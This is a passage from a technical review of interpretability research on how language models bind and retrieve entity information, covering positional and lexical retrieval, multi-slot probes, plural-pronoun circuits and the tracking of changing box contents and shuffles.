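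| Version of the formula | Target first | Target in the middle | Target last |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three terms | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| All three, with one-hot position | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Gaussian position and pointer | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Gaussian position and name | 0.69 | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| Gaussian position alone | 0.69 | 0.84 | 0.74 |
| Name and pointer, no position | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
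| One-hot position alone | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| Equal probability for every group | 0.44 | 0.57 | 0.49 |

The full formula averages 0.95. One-hot position, which Gur-Arieh and colleagues call the prevailing view, averages 0.44, below the 0.50 average from treating every group as equally likely. One-hot position puts all its probability on one group, so it scores nothing when the model's answer comes from a neighbouring group.

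This exaggerates the contrast between 0.95 and 0.44. The researchers who found positional retrieval did not claim that it always selects the exact group. Gur-Arieh and colleagues note that earlier work on lists of seven had found only a weak match between position and the model's answers. Gaussian position alone is a fairer comparison and scores 0.69 to 0.84. In Qwen2.5 7B, it scores 0.78 to 0.86 on the same task, against 0.92 to 0.94 for the full formula. Much of the full formula's improvement over the one-hot version therefore comes from letting position be imprecise.

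The other mechanisms still matter, and their contributions vary with the target's position as expected from left-to-right attention. When the target comes first, Gaussian position alone scores 0.69. Adding the pointer raises the score to 0.94, while adding the name doesn't raise it. When the target comes last, adding the name raises the score from 0.74 to 0.92, while adding the pointer raises it by only 0.01.

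The researchers compared the formula with averages over many prompts, so a similarity of 0.95 doesn't mean that it predicts 95% of individual answers. The formula also only adds its terms, so it leaves out how nearby signals strengthen or suppress one another. Replacing the bell curve with the model's actual average response to position raises the similarity by only 0.01 or 0.02 in Gemma but by 0.04 to 0.06 in Qwen, so the bell curve fits Qwen less well.

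### Filler text and the middle of long inputs

Real documents rarely list facts one after another, so Gur-Arieh and colleagues put filler between the groups in the box task, using sentences such as "this is a known fact" that contain nothing to bind. They inserted up to 500 tokens between groups, or about 10,000 in all.

Gemma 2 2B's behaviour hardly changed at first, even when filler made the text ten times as long. With more filler, lexical retrieval weakened, and slightly more of the answers came from the patched position or near it. Positional retrieval also became less precise. At 10,000 tokens, the patched index had almost no influence for groups in the first half of the list, except the very first, but its influence stayed stronger in the second half.

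As the name becomes less useful for retrieval, the model has to rely on an index that is also becoming less accurate. The researchers suggest that this could explain why models tend to overlook information in the middle of long inputs, a problem known as "lost in the middle".

This is plausible, but the experiment doesn't establish it. The weak region covers nearly the whole first half of the list, not just its middle. The results also come from patched runs, where the mechanisms lead to different groups, so they don't show that the unpatched model makes more mistakes in the same places or that a poor index causes those mistakes. The filler was designed to avoid other people and facts that compete with the one in the question, but real documents contain them.

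### Other models and another balance

In *Shifting Mechanisms*, Enouen and Galhotra (2026) repeated the patching experiment on 22 instruction-tuned models from eight families, again with twenty groups. They used all ten tasks and asked for every member of the group, giving 29 combinations of task and target. They confirmed that reflexive retrieval is more common than lexical retrieval when the target comes first and less common when the target comes last.

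But the importance of position depended on how the model encoded it. Thirteen of the 22 models use rotary position embeddings (RoPE) the same way in every layer, as do all nine that Gur-Arieh and colleagues studied. The other nine of the 22 are hybrids that treat position differently in different layers. Some, for example, leave RoPE out of the layers that attend to the whole text. The table gives the percentage of patched answers for six of the 22 models.

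| Model | RoPE | Positional | Lexical | Reflexive | Other answer | No effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 72B | Uniform | 46.0 | 8.4 | 16.4 | 21.9 | 7.3 |
| Qwen3 8B | Uniform | 29.3 | 18.9 | 12.9 | 35.4 | 3.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Uniform | 24.1 | 23.1 | 17.4 | 27.4 | 8.0 |
| Command R7B | Hybrid | 21.8 | 23.8 | 17.5 | 30.8 | 6.1 |
| Gemma 3 27B | Hybrid | 20.9 | 19.7 | 42.5 | 14.5 | 2.4 |
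| Gemma 4 2B | Hybrid | 17.1 | 33.1 | 28.0 | 18.8 | 3.0 |

Position has the largest share of the three mechanisms in every model with uniform RoPE, while either names or pointers do in every hybrid. The two classes are close at the boundary, though, where Llama 3.1 8B and Command R7B differ by only a few points, and they overlap on some individual tasks. Names and pointers together have a larger combined share than position in nine of the thirteen models with uniform RoPE.

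The families differ in training data and much else besides position encoding. To isolate its effect, Enouen and Galhotra examined three small models that another team had trained with the same settings. One has RoPE and full attention in every layer. In the other two, every second layer attends only to a window of 128 tokens, and one of these two has RoPE only in the windowed layers. These are the results for the box task:

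| Attention and RoPE | Positional answers | Lexical answers | Probe accuracy for order index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full attention, RoPE everywhere | 17.6% | 56.6% | 94.8% |
| Windows, RoPE everywhere | 19.4% | 46.6% | 91.6% |
| Windows, RoPE only in windowed layers | 10.0% | 68.6% | 82.7% |

Attention windows alone did not reduce positional retrieval, but removing RoPE from the layers without windows nearly halved it. The order index also became harder to decode from the activations, while a probe for the object in each box stayed at about 99% in all three models. Enouen and Galhotra suggest that the layers with position information attend to too little of the text to count groups across it, and that the layers that attend to the whole text have to infer position without being given it. All three models relied mainly on lexical retrieval in this task, including the one with RoPE in every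 layer, so uniform RoPE doesn't guarantee that a model will retrieve mainly by position.

They also tested whether the balance of mechanisms affects what a model is good at. In one test, a long text contains four keys, each made of four hyphenated words and paired with a number, and the model has to give the number for one key. When the keys had no words in common, the model with full attention and RoPE everywhere scored 97%, and the model with RoPE only in windowed layers scored 88%. When the keys shared two words, the scores were 85% and 57%. But on two tasks that ask for several numbers at once, the model with RoPE only in windowed layers scored 81% and 86%, while the other model scored 35% on both.

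Enouen and Galhotra attribute the first result to the shift towards lexical retrieval, which should have more trouble with similar keys. But similar keys could also mislead positional retrieval, because a model has to recognise a key before it can know the key's order index. The model with windows and RoPE everywhere also lost accuracy on this test, scoring 75% with two shared words, although its balance of mechanisms was close to the full-attention model's. In longer texts, about half of its errors contained none of the four numbers and were mostly repetitive output, so not all of its errors came from retrieval.

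Training data can also change how much a model relies on each mechanism. In *Seeing to Generalize*, Buzeta, del Rio and colleagues (2026) trained a twelve-layer transformer on texts that assigned colours to shapes and letters to the same shapes, followed by a question about which letter went with a given colour. The model reached perfect accuracy on lists of up to eight shapes, the maximum in training, but averaged 37% on longer lists. Patching showed that it relied almost entirely on position in its final layer.

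They then trained the model on pictures of the coloured shapes before reintroducing the texts. A shape can be anywhere in a picture, so its position doesn't help the model find the answer. After this training, the model retrieved answers mainly by content, and its accuracy on longer lists of text rose to 70%. Spreading the words over a wider range of token positions, without pictures, raised accuracy only to 58%, and the model still retrieved answers mostly by position.

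Buzeta and colleagues found a shift in the same direction in released models. They measured the ratio of lexical to positional retrieval strength in three generations of Qwen. The ratio was higher in the versions trained on images, rising from 1.38 to 1.50 for Qwen 2, from 1.22 to 1.28 for Qwen 2.5 and from 1.82 to 2.46 for Qwen 3.

These ratios indicate that lexical retrieval is stronger than positional retrieval even in the text-only models, which conflicts with Enouen and Galhotra's results. Their shares for Qwen3 8B, for example, give a lexical-to-positional ratio of about 0.65. Both teams used Gur-Arieh and colleagues' method, but the result depends on the task and the layer, so a single ratio is weak evidence about a model in general.

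The prompt may also affect the position signal. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* reports partial evidence that this signal is blurred in Gemma models. After an object is removed from a box in the text, objects in other boxes also become less likely as answers. This pattern mostly or entirely disappeared when the prompt included two worked examples.

The list of three mechanisms may also be incomplete. Enouen and Galhotra briefly tested RecurrentGemma 2B and Granite 4.0-H 1B, which replace most of their attention layers with layers that carry a running summary of the text. Nearly half of these models' patched answers matched none of the three predictions, and reflexive retrieval was rarer than in any other model tested. The two models may retrieve answers in some other way, or they may be too small to do the task cleanly.

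## Whether one token can carry several entities

In positional, lexical and reflexive retrieval, the model finds an entity group's information at a token inside that group. But attention can copy information forward from one group to the next, so the tokens about Pete may also hold information about Ann. Bogdan and Lindsey (2026), in *Slot Machines*, looked for traces of earlier characters in the tokens that describe later ones. Dang, Nouwen and Poesio (2026), in *A Circuit for Plural Reference*, studied how a model comes to predict "them" to refer to two people.

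### A probe with several slots

Bogdan and Lindsey generated 10,000 texts that each introduce eight characters for a story. Every character gets four sentences that imply one of 15 traits, such as calm or athletic. They saved Qwen3-32B's activation in layer 45 of 64 at the end of each sentence and trained a probe to predict the trait of every character introduced so far.

An ordinary probe has one set of weights for "calm". If the model encodes "this character is calm" and "the previous character was calm" in different directions, one set of weights can't read both. The multi-slot probe therefore has several classifiers, called slots, which all the characters share. It also has a router for each place in the list, which decides how much each slot counts. For an activation h and the e-th character, the router's weights and the predicted traits are

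α_e = softmax(R_eᵀh)

p_e = softmax(Σ_k α_e,k W_kᵀh)

where R_e belongs to the router and W_k to slot k. Training adjusts the routers and slots together to reduce the error over all characters and sentences. Nobody specifies what each slot is for.

Suppose Ann is athletic, Pete is calm, and the activation comes from a sentence about Pete. Slot 0 gives "calm" a score of 4 and "athletic" a score of 0, and slot 1 does the reverse. Ann's router gives the slots weights of 0.1 and 0.9, so "athletic" gets 3.6 and "calm" gets 0.4. Pete's router has the opposite weights and selects "calm".

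In the trained probe, one slot specialised in the character being described and another in the character described just before. Bogdan and Lindsey call these the current-entity and prior-entity slots. The table gives the probe's accuracy on held-out texts, averaged over all characters and sentences.

| Model | 1 slot | 2 slots | 3 slots | 4 slots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 29.7% | 47.0% | 54.2% | 56.3% |
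| Qwen3-0.6B | 28.7% | 44.1% | 49.7% | 50.3% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 29.7% | 46.6% | 51.0% | 51.0% |

These scores look low because most predictions are about characters from further back. Each text yields 144 predictions, of which 32 are about the current character and 28 are about the previous one. A probe that always got the current character right and otherwise guessed among the 15 traits would score about 27%. If it also always got the previous character right, it would score about 46%. The one-slot and two-slot results are close to these figures.

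Accuracy was nearly perfect for the current character, high for the previous one, and lower for older ones, except that the first character in the list could still be read far into the text. Separate probes for every combination of character and sentence had an overall accuracy of 50.3% and showed the same pattern, so the routers didn't cause it.

The two main slots read different directions, and their weights have a correlation of only 0.11. Bogdan and Lindsey also measured how similar the traits are to one another within each slot, and these similarities had a correlation of 0.34 between the slots. This suggests that the prior-entity slot is not just a rotated copy of the current-entity slot, since rotation would preserve the similarities, but noise in the weights would also lower the correlation.

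The same two slots appeared when a user and an assistant took turns describing characters. Another slot held characters that the same speaker had described earlier, whether that speaker was the user or the assistant. The model had no fixed slot for either speaker, even when they described themselves.

### Which slots the model uses

The probe's accuracy shows that information about two characters is available at one token. To find out whether Qwen3-32B uses it, Bogdan and Lindsey switched to short lists that give each of six characters a single trait. One list begins "Zed is strong. Alice is tall. Bob is cool." and then describes Carol as funny, David as brave and Elaine as organised. They ran 200 trials for each kind of question.

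For "Who came after Alice?", they used a second text in which Alice and Carol had swapped places, so that David came after Alice. They copied only the activations at Bob's and David's sentences from this text into the first. The model's preference moved from Bob towards David. Bob and David have the same positions in both texts, so the order index can't explain the change. Copying the keys had a larger effect than copying the values, as one would expect if the model finds the answer by searching for a token that encodes "the previous character is Alice".

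They also asked whether any neighbouring characters had opposite traits. Here they couldn't use patching, because Bob's activation in a text with a conflict might already contain the conclusion that there is one. Instead they computed v(x), the average activation at a trait word when the *previous* character has trait x. At "cool" they added

0.1 × (v(uncool) − v(tall))

so that the activation would suggest an uncool neighbour instead of a tall one. Adding this to the input of the MLP layers made the model more likely to report a conflict, and subtracting it made a conflict less likely. Adding it to the keys and values did not induce a reported conflict. The MLPs at Bob's tokens therefore seem to compare the two characters before the question arrives.

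Questions about a single character gave a different result.

| Question | Effect of changing information about Alice at Bob's tokens | Effect of changing Alice's own tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Who came after Alice? | Answer moves towards David | Large |
| Do neighbours have opposite traits? | "Yes" becomes more or less likely, as predicted | "Yes" becomes more likely in both directions |
| Is anyone tall? | Virtually none | Model reports that someone is tall |
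| What is the tall character called? | None | Answer changes |

For the question about opposite traits, the result for Alice's own tokens probably reflects damage from the steering, since steering in opposite directions had the same effect. Bogdan and Lindsey plot all these effects as changes in logits but don't give numerical values.

The "Is anyone tall?" test is the strongest evidence that the model doesn't use the copy. Nobody in the patched list was tall, so the copied information at Bob's tokens didn't have to compete with another tall character, and the model still didn't report anyone as tall. The test that asks for a name is weaker evidence because Alice's own tokens still give the original answer, and the model might use them instead of the copy.

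The probe was tested on long descriptions, while the patching experiments used lists with one word per trait. The copied trait could therefore be weaker in the short lists, but it can't be absent, because steering with it changed the answers about conflicts. Whether the model uses this information depends on the question.

Other experiments have also found information about several entities at one token. Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *One mechanism for many mental spaces*, gave two objects different colours in reality and in a painting. At a later mention of one object, a probe read that object's colours only 7 to 9 percentage points more accurately than the other object's. This advantage disappeared after about 16 sentences of filler.

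Dawlah, McMillin and colleagues (2026), in *A Bag of Concepts?*, used sentences such as one where a doctor treats a nurse. A probe on the last token of the sentence identified who had which role with an accuracy of 0.975 to 0.989 in three models. But a probe trained on some pairs of nouns scored about 0.28 on a new pair, below the 0.5 expected from guessing, so it hadn't learned a general code for roles.

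They then removed the ten most active directions in the part of the activation that researchers can translate most directly into words. This had almost no effect on answers about roles when done at the last token. The edited part contained little role information there, so the result doesn't show that the model ignores that information. At the noun's own token, the same edit reduced Gemma-3-27B's accuracy on roles from 0.99 to 0.74 and left its recall of other facts largely intact. The other two models showed no comparable loss specific to roles.

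### Two bindings on one word

In most texts a model doesn't need the copy, because it can look back at each character's own tokens. Bogdan and Lindsey wrote sentences where that doesn't work: "Alice prepares and Bob consumes food. Bob prepares and Alice consumes drinks." The model has to link "food" to Alice as its preparer and Bob as its consumer. If it only added up "Alice," "prepares," "Bob" and "consumes" at "food," it would store the same thing when Bob prepared the food and Alice consumed it. This is the same problem as with the green square and the blue circle.

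They tested models on 400 prompts, each asking for one of the two objects, so guessing gives 50% accuracy. A model that stored one correct pairing at each object and guessed about the other would get 75%.

Qwen3-32B barely beat chance. Much larger open models, including Qwen3-235B, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama-3.3-70B, often gave wrong answers too. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, which were frontier models at the time, succeeded most consistently. Within each family the more capable model did better, with Gemini 3 Pro ahead of Gemini 2.5 Pro and Opus 4.5 ahead of Sonnet 4.5. The models differ in age, size and training, so these comparisons don't show which of those factors matters.

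Most models were almost perfect when four separate sentences stated the same facts. They also did much better with "Food is prepared by Alice and consumed by Bob", where each name comes after the object and can store its own pairing. Bogdan and Lindsey conclude that the difficulty comes from having to store two pairings on one token.

That is a reasonable explanation, but the experiment only measures answers. "Alice prepares and Bob consumes food" is also an unusual construction, and neither control sentence has the same grammar. A model may fail to infer that Alice prepares the food, and then it would have no second pairing to store.

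It is also unclear how the better models succeed. Bogdan and Lindsey suggest that the models might have a direction for each combination, such as "Alice prepares", which resembles Smolensky's products of roles and fillers. Alternatively, the models might put each name-verb pair in its own slot, or store one pair at "food" and the other at the full stop. A model that reasons in writing can avoid the problem by restating the sentence as two simpler ones.

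### Choosing between "them" and "her"

A plural pronoun also refers to two entities at one point in the text. Dang and colleagues used prompts such as "When John saw Mary and her sister, he waved at", which could continue with "them" or "her". A matching prompt replaced "sister" with "bike". People don't usually wave at bikes, so the model should prefer "her" there.

They first measured how the wording affects the choice, using the probability of the plural pronoun minus that of the singular one. The coefficients of their regression imply these averages when the two people differ in gender:

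| Phrase | Joined by "and" | Joined by "with" |
|---|---|---|
| Mary, David | 0.33 | −0.34 |
| Mary, her brother | 0.13 | −0.46 |
| Mary, her bike | −0.53 | −0.63 |

So the model's preference for "them" depends on whether the two people are the same kind of thing and how the sentence joins them, not just on there being two. Experiments with human readers have found the same.

To find the components responsible, Dang and colleagues generated 300 prompts with a second person and 300 with an object. They kept the prompts with two people for which the model predicted a plural, replaced activations with those from the matching prompts, and measured the percentage change in the probability of "them". In Qwen3-1.7B they identified three kinds of attention head:

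- **Pronoun interpretation** (layer 13, head 6): "he" attends to John and "her" to Mary. If the prompt continues with "them", that word attends to the whole phrase "Mary and her sister".
- **Plurality formation** (layer 17, head 9): the last token attends to the whole phrase when its members make a good plural. With "her bike" it attends only as far as "her", and with "Mary with her sister" it almost ignores the sister.
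- **Pronoun selection** (layer 23, heads 12 and 13): the last token attends to both Mary and the sister, and more to the sister. In the bike prompt it attends to Mary.

Layer 23 was the only layer whose attention directly affected the output. The more its two heads attended to the second entity rather than the first, the more the model favoured the plural, with correlations of 0.78 and 0.77. But both correlations pool the prompts about sisters with those about bikes, so they may largely reflect the difference between the two sets.

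Patching the query of the pronoun selection heads at the last token made no difference, but patching their keys and values at "sister" sharply reduced the probability of "them". The query apparently works the same way in both prompts, and the choice of pronoun depends on the keys and values at the second noun. These might encode that Mary and her sister form a group, or only that a sister, unlike a bike, is a person.

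The proposed route between the heads also has a gap. Dang and colleagues report that the plurality formation head affects the pronoun selection heads through their value vector at "sister". But the attention patterns for which the head is named show it gathering information at the last token, and information can't pass from there back to "sister". The head could affect their query at the last token, but patching that query had no effect. It may also do something relevant at "sister", which the attention patterns for the last token wouldn't show.

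The attention patterns also appeared with a second sentence template and in Qwen3-0.6B and GPT2-medium. Dang and colleagues don't claim that the circuit is complete or that its heads work only on pronouns. They found that a late MLP layer strongly affects the plural, but did not investigate what the layer does.

### One passage through both accounts

On Bogdan and Lindsey's account, when a model reads "Ann is tall. Pete is calm.", the activation at "calm" holds Pete's trait in the current-entity slot and Ann's in the prior-entity slot. The model uses the copy of Ann's information at Pete's tokens to answer who came after Ann, but uses Ann's own tokens to answer whether anyone is tall.

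According to Dang and colleagues, the last "at" attends to both names in "Ann and Pete", though more to Pete, and the model predicts "them". Changing the phrase to "Ann with Pete" makes "her" more likely.

In both accounts, the model looks up individuals at their own tokens, and the second entity's tokens matter when the answer depends on how the two entities are related. The "Pete" token may contribute to "them" partly because it contains a copy of Ann's information. Nobody has tested this, but researchers could do so in Qwen3-0.6B, which has both the slots and the attention patterns.

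Neither study examines what the model stores at the pronoun. If the text continues "They were hungry", the model has to attach hunger to both Ann and Pete, and it might do so by copying two tags to "They" or by creating a new one for the pair. Dang and colleagues also leave out groups of three and people whom the text mentions separately, as in "Ann met Pete. They went home." Their earlier behavioural study, *Can LLMs Detect Ambiguous Plural Reference?* (Dang, Nouwen and Poesio, 2025), included such separate mentions. When models had to say whom a pronoun referred to, or whether it was ambiguous, their answers depended heavily on the wording of the prompt.

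## How models handle bindings that change

If a text says the apple is in Box F and then says someone moves it to Box Q, the first binding is out of date. Attention only carries information forward, so the model can't correct what it stored at the first sentence. It could write a new record of the boxes at the sentence about the move, before any question. Or it could keep the information from both sentences and work out where the apple is only when asked.

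### Boxes with operations

In the original box task by Kim and Schuster, between one and twelve operations change the contents of seven boxes by adding, removing or moving objects. In 2023, only the GPT-3.5 models could follow the changes, while GPT-3 and Flan-T5 could not. Kim and Schuster suspected that GPT-3.5 had learned to track states from the large amounts of code in its training data, because programs constantly change the values of variables. They also found that T5, a smaller model trained mostly on ordinary text, could learn a fair amount of tracking through fine-tuning.

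Because OpenAI had published little about how GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 differed, Kim, Schuster and Toshniwal (2024), in *Code Pretraining Improves Entity Tracking Abilities of Language Models*, compared open models with versions further trained on code. They scored boxes separately by how many operations had affected them, since a model can copy the contents of an untouched box from the description. The original Llama 7B was right about 98% of untouched boxes but 4% of changed ones.

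Code training clearly helped Llama 2 13B and 70B and a 7B DeepSeek model, but made little difference to Llama 2 7B or Gemma 8B. The best model, an instruction-tuned Code Llama 70B, was right for 65% of the boxes whose contents had changed. However, the gains may come partly from extra training rather than from code, because the code models had trained for longer than their base models and no control model received the same amount of additional ordinary text.

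Additional maths training did not consistently help. FLoat-7B, whose arithmetic training had improved its recall of static boxes in Prakash and colleagues' experiments, scored only 6% on boxes whose contents had changed. Neither FLoat-7B nor Llama 7B beat random guessing among the objects mentioned with the box.

*Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, by Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), gives scores for two later models. An answer counts as correct only if it lists exactly the right objects.

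| Operations on the box | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B, two worked examples | 91% | 74% | 72% | 66% | 69% | 67% | 57% |
| Llama-3.1-70B, no examples or instructions | 29% | 56% | 27% | 43% | 30% | 50% | 26% |
| CodeLlama-13B, no examples or instructions | 5% | 23% | 5% | 12% | 6% | 10% | 1% |

Models do better on stories. For *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models*, Drożdż and Heilbron (2026) wrote short narratives in which people carry objects from place to place. Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B stayed near 100% accuracy even with four objects and four locations. Human readers had 40 seconds to read each story. When they had to write the answer themselves, they scored 87% on the simplest stories and 65% on stories with three objects.

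Drożdż and Heilbron argue that the box task is more like executing a program than reading, and so underestimates models. But the two tasks also differ in what a model has to find. In the stories, it has to locate one object, and the last sentence that moves the object is often enough. In the box task, it has to list a box's contents, which means finding every object that entered the box and leaving out those that left. All these models date from 2024 or earlier, so their scores are weak evidence of what the best current systems can do.

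### Looking for an updated record

Tang and colleagues tested whether the model builds a record of all the boxes as it reads. They trained linear probes on the last token of prompts ending in "Box 1 contains the". One set of probes predicted which box held each object, and another predicted only whether the object was in the box named at the end of the prompt.

In CodeLlama-13B, the probes for all the boxes were right less than 30% of the time about objects mentioned in the text, compared with 12% by chance. The probes for the box in question were right almost 90% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Llama-3.1-70B showed the same pattern. The 90% overstates how well these probes identify what is in the box, because most of the mentioned objects are in other boxes. When the probes predicted that an object was in the box, they were right only 57% of the time.

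Tang and colleagues found that a box's earlier contents and its final contents were most readable in about the same layers. If the model applied the operations one after another in successive layers once it knew which box mattered, the earlier contents should be readable in earlier layers and the final contents in later ones. The researchers also found little information about a box's updated contents at the operations that changed it. They conclude that models collect the relevant information in parallel when the question arrives, rather than tracking states step by step.

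The evidence is weaker than this conclusion suggests. The researchers gave the models no worked examples in the probing experiments, and both models did poorly in that setting, as the table shows. We shouldn't expect a model that usually gets the boxes wrong to have an accurate record of them. Llama-3.1-70B does much better with two examples, but the probes don't show what it stores in that case. Linear probes on single tokens would also miss a record spread over several tokens.

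### Putting in and taking out

When the text puts a new object into a box, the model seems to bind it much like the original contents. Tang and colleagues used path patching on CodeLlama-13B and found four groups of heads that handle new objects, with the same roles as the groups in the static circuit. The heads that pass on the position and fetch the object overlapped considerably with those for the original contents, but the heads earlier in the chain were mostly different. Still, the subspace that carries the order index of an original object worked equally well for a new one.

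These experiments included only prompts where the first object the model named was correct. When a box held both an original object and a new one, CodeLlama-13B rarely listed both, and its complete answer was right only 19% of the time. The circuit explains how the model finds either object, but not how it would combine them.

Models handle removal differently. After "Remove the jar from Box 2", a model must stop listing the jar among the contents of Box 2 to be correct. Tang and colleagues trained probes to classify each pair of object and box as absent, present or removed. The probes could detect the removal at both the "jar" and "2" tokens. Erasing the directions used by the probes at "jar" brought the jar back into the model's answer, but erasing them at "2" did not.

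So the tag that affects the answer marks the jar as removed, without specifying the box. In the original dataset this causes no errors, because each object exists only once. Tang and colleagues predicted that it would cause errors in other texts, and tested this with 300 prompts of each of three kinds. The table shows how often the models wrongly left out the object.

| Text | Should be in the answer | CodeLlama-13B | Llama-3.1-70B |
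|---|---|---|---|
| The hat is in Box 3. Remove the hat from Box 0. | Hat, in Box 3 | 84% | 49% |
| Boxes 0 and 3 each hold a pill. Remove the pill from Box 0. | Pill, in Box 3 | 56% | 27% |
| Remove the peach from Box 1. Put the peach in Box 0. | Peach, in Box 0 | 62% | 1% |

The second kind of text is the best test. The first contains an impossible instruction, and a human reader might also assume that the writer meant Box 3. In the second, erasing the tag restored the pill in about three quarters of the failures in both models, which confirms that the tag was largely responsible for them. In the third, the larger model almost always accounted for the peach's return, which requires using the order of the two operations, so it isn't limited to this tag.

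Moving an object appears to combine the two mechanisms. The model tags the object as removed and binds it to its new box.

### One swap under two hypotheses

Oh and Demberg studied how four instruction-tuned models handle a single swap. In their example, Box R contains the rabbit, Box S the sock and Box T the toy. Next comes an instruction to swap the items in Box S and Box R, followed by a question about what Box R contains. The swap instruction doesn't name the objects, whereas a removal instruction does.

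They compare a global update with what they call retrieval-conditioned rebinding. Both start with the binding IDs that Feng and Steinhardt proposed.

| Stage | Global update | Retrieval-conditioned rebinding |
|---|---|---|
| Description | R and rabbit have ID 0, S and sock 1, T and toy 2 | The same |
| Swap sentence | The model writes a complete new record: R–sock, S–rabbit, T–toy | The old pairs stay, and the model stores only that IDs 0 and 1 change places |
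| Question about R | It looks up R in the new record | It takes R's ID, 0, and changes it to 1 |
| Answer | It reads "sock" from the record | It finds the object with ID 1 in the description, "sock" |

In the second account, the model handles the swap by applying a function ρ to the ID in the question, where ρ(0) = 1, ρ(1) = 0 and ρ(2) = 2, and the objects keep their original IDs.

Oh and Demberg patched activations at each token and layer of Gemma 2 9B to distinguish the accounts. Information about the object went directly from "sock" in the description to the end of the prompt, while information about the boxes went through the swap sentence and the question. They argue that if the model had stored a complete new record, information about the sock should have passed through the updated representation of its box.

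That argument doesn't rule out every kind of global update. The model could write new IDs for all the boxes at the swap sentence and still fetch the sock from the description later.

To test this possibility more directly, the researchers patched the full stop after the swap sentence with its activation from a text that implied different contents, then asked about each of the three boxes. If that token held a complete record, the patch should have changed all three answers, but it affected only one box. Patching the colon at the end of the prompt had a stronger effect on every box. The results were similar with five boxes and an additional, irrelevant swap.

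The stronger effect at the colon isn't surprising, since the colon comes after the question and the model may have nearly finished computing the answer by then. The local effect at the full stop is better evidence against a global update, although a complete record could still be spread over the other tokens in the swap sentence.

### The heads that carry the swap

Oh and Demberg then used path patching to find the heads involved and removed those that contributed less than 1%. The remaining circuits contain 4% to 11% of each model's heads.

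| Model | Full model's accuracy | Circuit's accuracy | Random heads | Heads in the circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 1.00 | 0.89 | 0.34 | 38 of 672 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.38 | 83 of 768 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.34 | 42 of 672 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.99 | 0.84 | 0.38 | 40 of 1,024 |

In Gemma 2 9B, the 38 heads work in four stages:

1. A single "swap position transmitter" in layer 17 passes binding information along through the swap sentence.
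2. Nine "position updaters" use it to attend to the box whose binding now applies.
3. Seventeen "dereferencers" bring the resulting ID to the colon.
4. Eleven "answer retrievers" use that ID to attend to "sock" in the description and raise its score.

Three of the nine updaters are in layers before the transmitter, so they must get their input elsewhere. The right object also leads the others by an average of only 2.8 logits in the circuit, compared with 8.9 in the full model.

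To check that the dereferencers select a place rather than carry the object, the researchers replaced only the dereferencers' attention patterns, using patterns from a text in which the answer was the first object listed. The logit of the rabbit, the first object in the original text, rose by 6.8.

They also changed the binding IDs inside the dereferencers' queries and keys. If a query finds its target by matching IDs, changing the ID in only the query or only the key should redirect attention, and changing it in both should have no net effect, as with Feng and Steinhardt's name and country tags. The table shows the change in the log ratio of attention to the other pair over attention to the original pair.

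| ID changed in | Gemma 2 9B | Gemma 3 12B | Llama 3.2 3B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queries | 2.66 | 0.26 | −0.46 | 0.18 |
| Keys | 2.08 | 0.29 | 1.32 | 1.20 |
| Both | −0.12 | −0.04 | 1.69 | 0.98 |
| Random direction | −0.28 | −0.12 | −0.10 | 0.17 |

Gemma 2 9B fits the prediction well. A shift of 2.66 means the ratio grew about fourteenfold. Oh and Demberg see the same pattern in Gemma 3 12B, but the effects are so small that the evidence for matching IDs comes mainly from one model. In the Llama models, the changes to the two sides don't cancel out, so their queries must either match the right keys in some other way or encode the ID in directions that the averages missed.

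### Composing many shuffles

A model can easily apply a single swap when the question arrives. After a long series of swaps, it has to combine them in the right order, because the same swaps in a different order can lead to a different result. Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) studied this problem in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, using shuffles of three or five objects instead of ordinary language. They trained GPT-2 and Pythia models, some from scratch and some after ordinary pretraining, to read a series of up to 100 shuffles and give the order of the objects after each one.

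A model could apply one shuffle per layer, from left to right, or combine all the shuffles within a fixed number of layers. The researchers found no evidence of either method. All the trained models they classified fitted one of two other algorithms.

The first is an associative scan, which combines neighbouring shuffles before applying them to the objects. Suppose the objects start in the order ABC and the text gives four swaps: first and second, second and third, first and second, first and third. Applying them one at a time gives BAC, BCA, CBA and ABC. An associative scan instead starts by combining the swaps in pairs. The first pair moves the front object to the back, and the second pair moves the back object to the front. These cancel out, so the final order is ABC. Each layer doubles the number of shuffles combined, so 100 shuffles need seven layers.

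The second algorithm starts with a shortcut based on parity. Every shuffle amounts to either an even or an odd number of swaps, and the parity of the whole series depends only on how many of its shuffles are odd. The order of the shuffles doesn't affect the parity, so the model can compute it in a few early layers. With four swaps the total is even, which leaves only ABC, BCA and CAB of the six possible arrangements. The model then uses an associative scan to choose among them.

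Li and colleagues told the two algorithms apart in several ways:

- **Patching.** They changed the first shuffle in a series, then restored the original activations for all tokens up to a certain point, one layer at a time. In deeper layers they had to restore exponentially more tokens to recover the original answer, as an associative scan predicts. In models that used the shortcut, restoring fewer tokens recovered part of the answer but not its parity.
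- **Probes.** In models with the shortcut, probes could read the parity in early layers, well before the complete order. In the others, they could read it only in the last layer or not at all.
- **Attention.** Models with the shortcut had early heads that attended mainly to odd shuffles. The strongest did so for 90% of the series lengths tested, compared with 3% for the strongest in a model without the shortcut.
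- **Longer series.** Models with the shortcut still got the parity right at lengths where they no longer got the order right. In the other models, both failed at the same length.

Pretrained Pythia models tended to learn the plain associative scan, which usually worked better on longer series, while Pythia models trained from scratch tended to learn the shortcut. GPT-2 models were split about evenly. The order of the training data could also change which one a model learned, so the task alone doesn't determine the mechanism. Li and colleagues caution that their tests can rule algorithms out but can't prove that a model implements one exactly.

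### What a fixed number of layers can do

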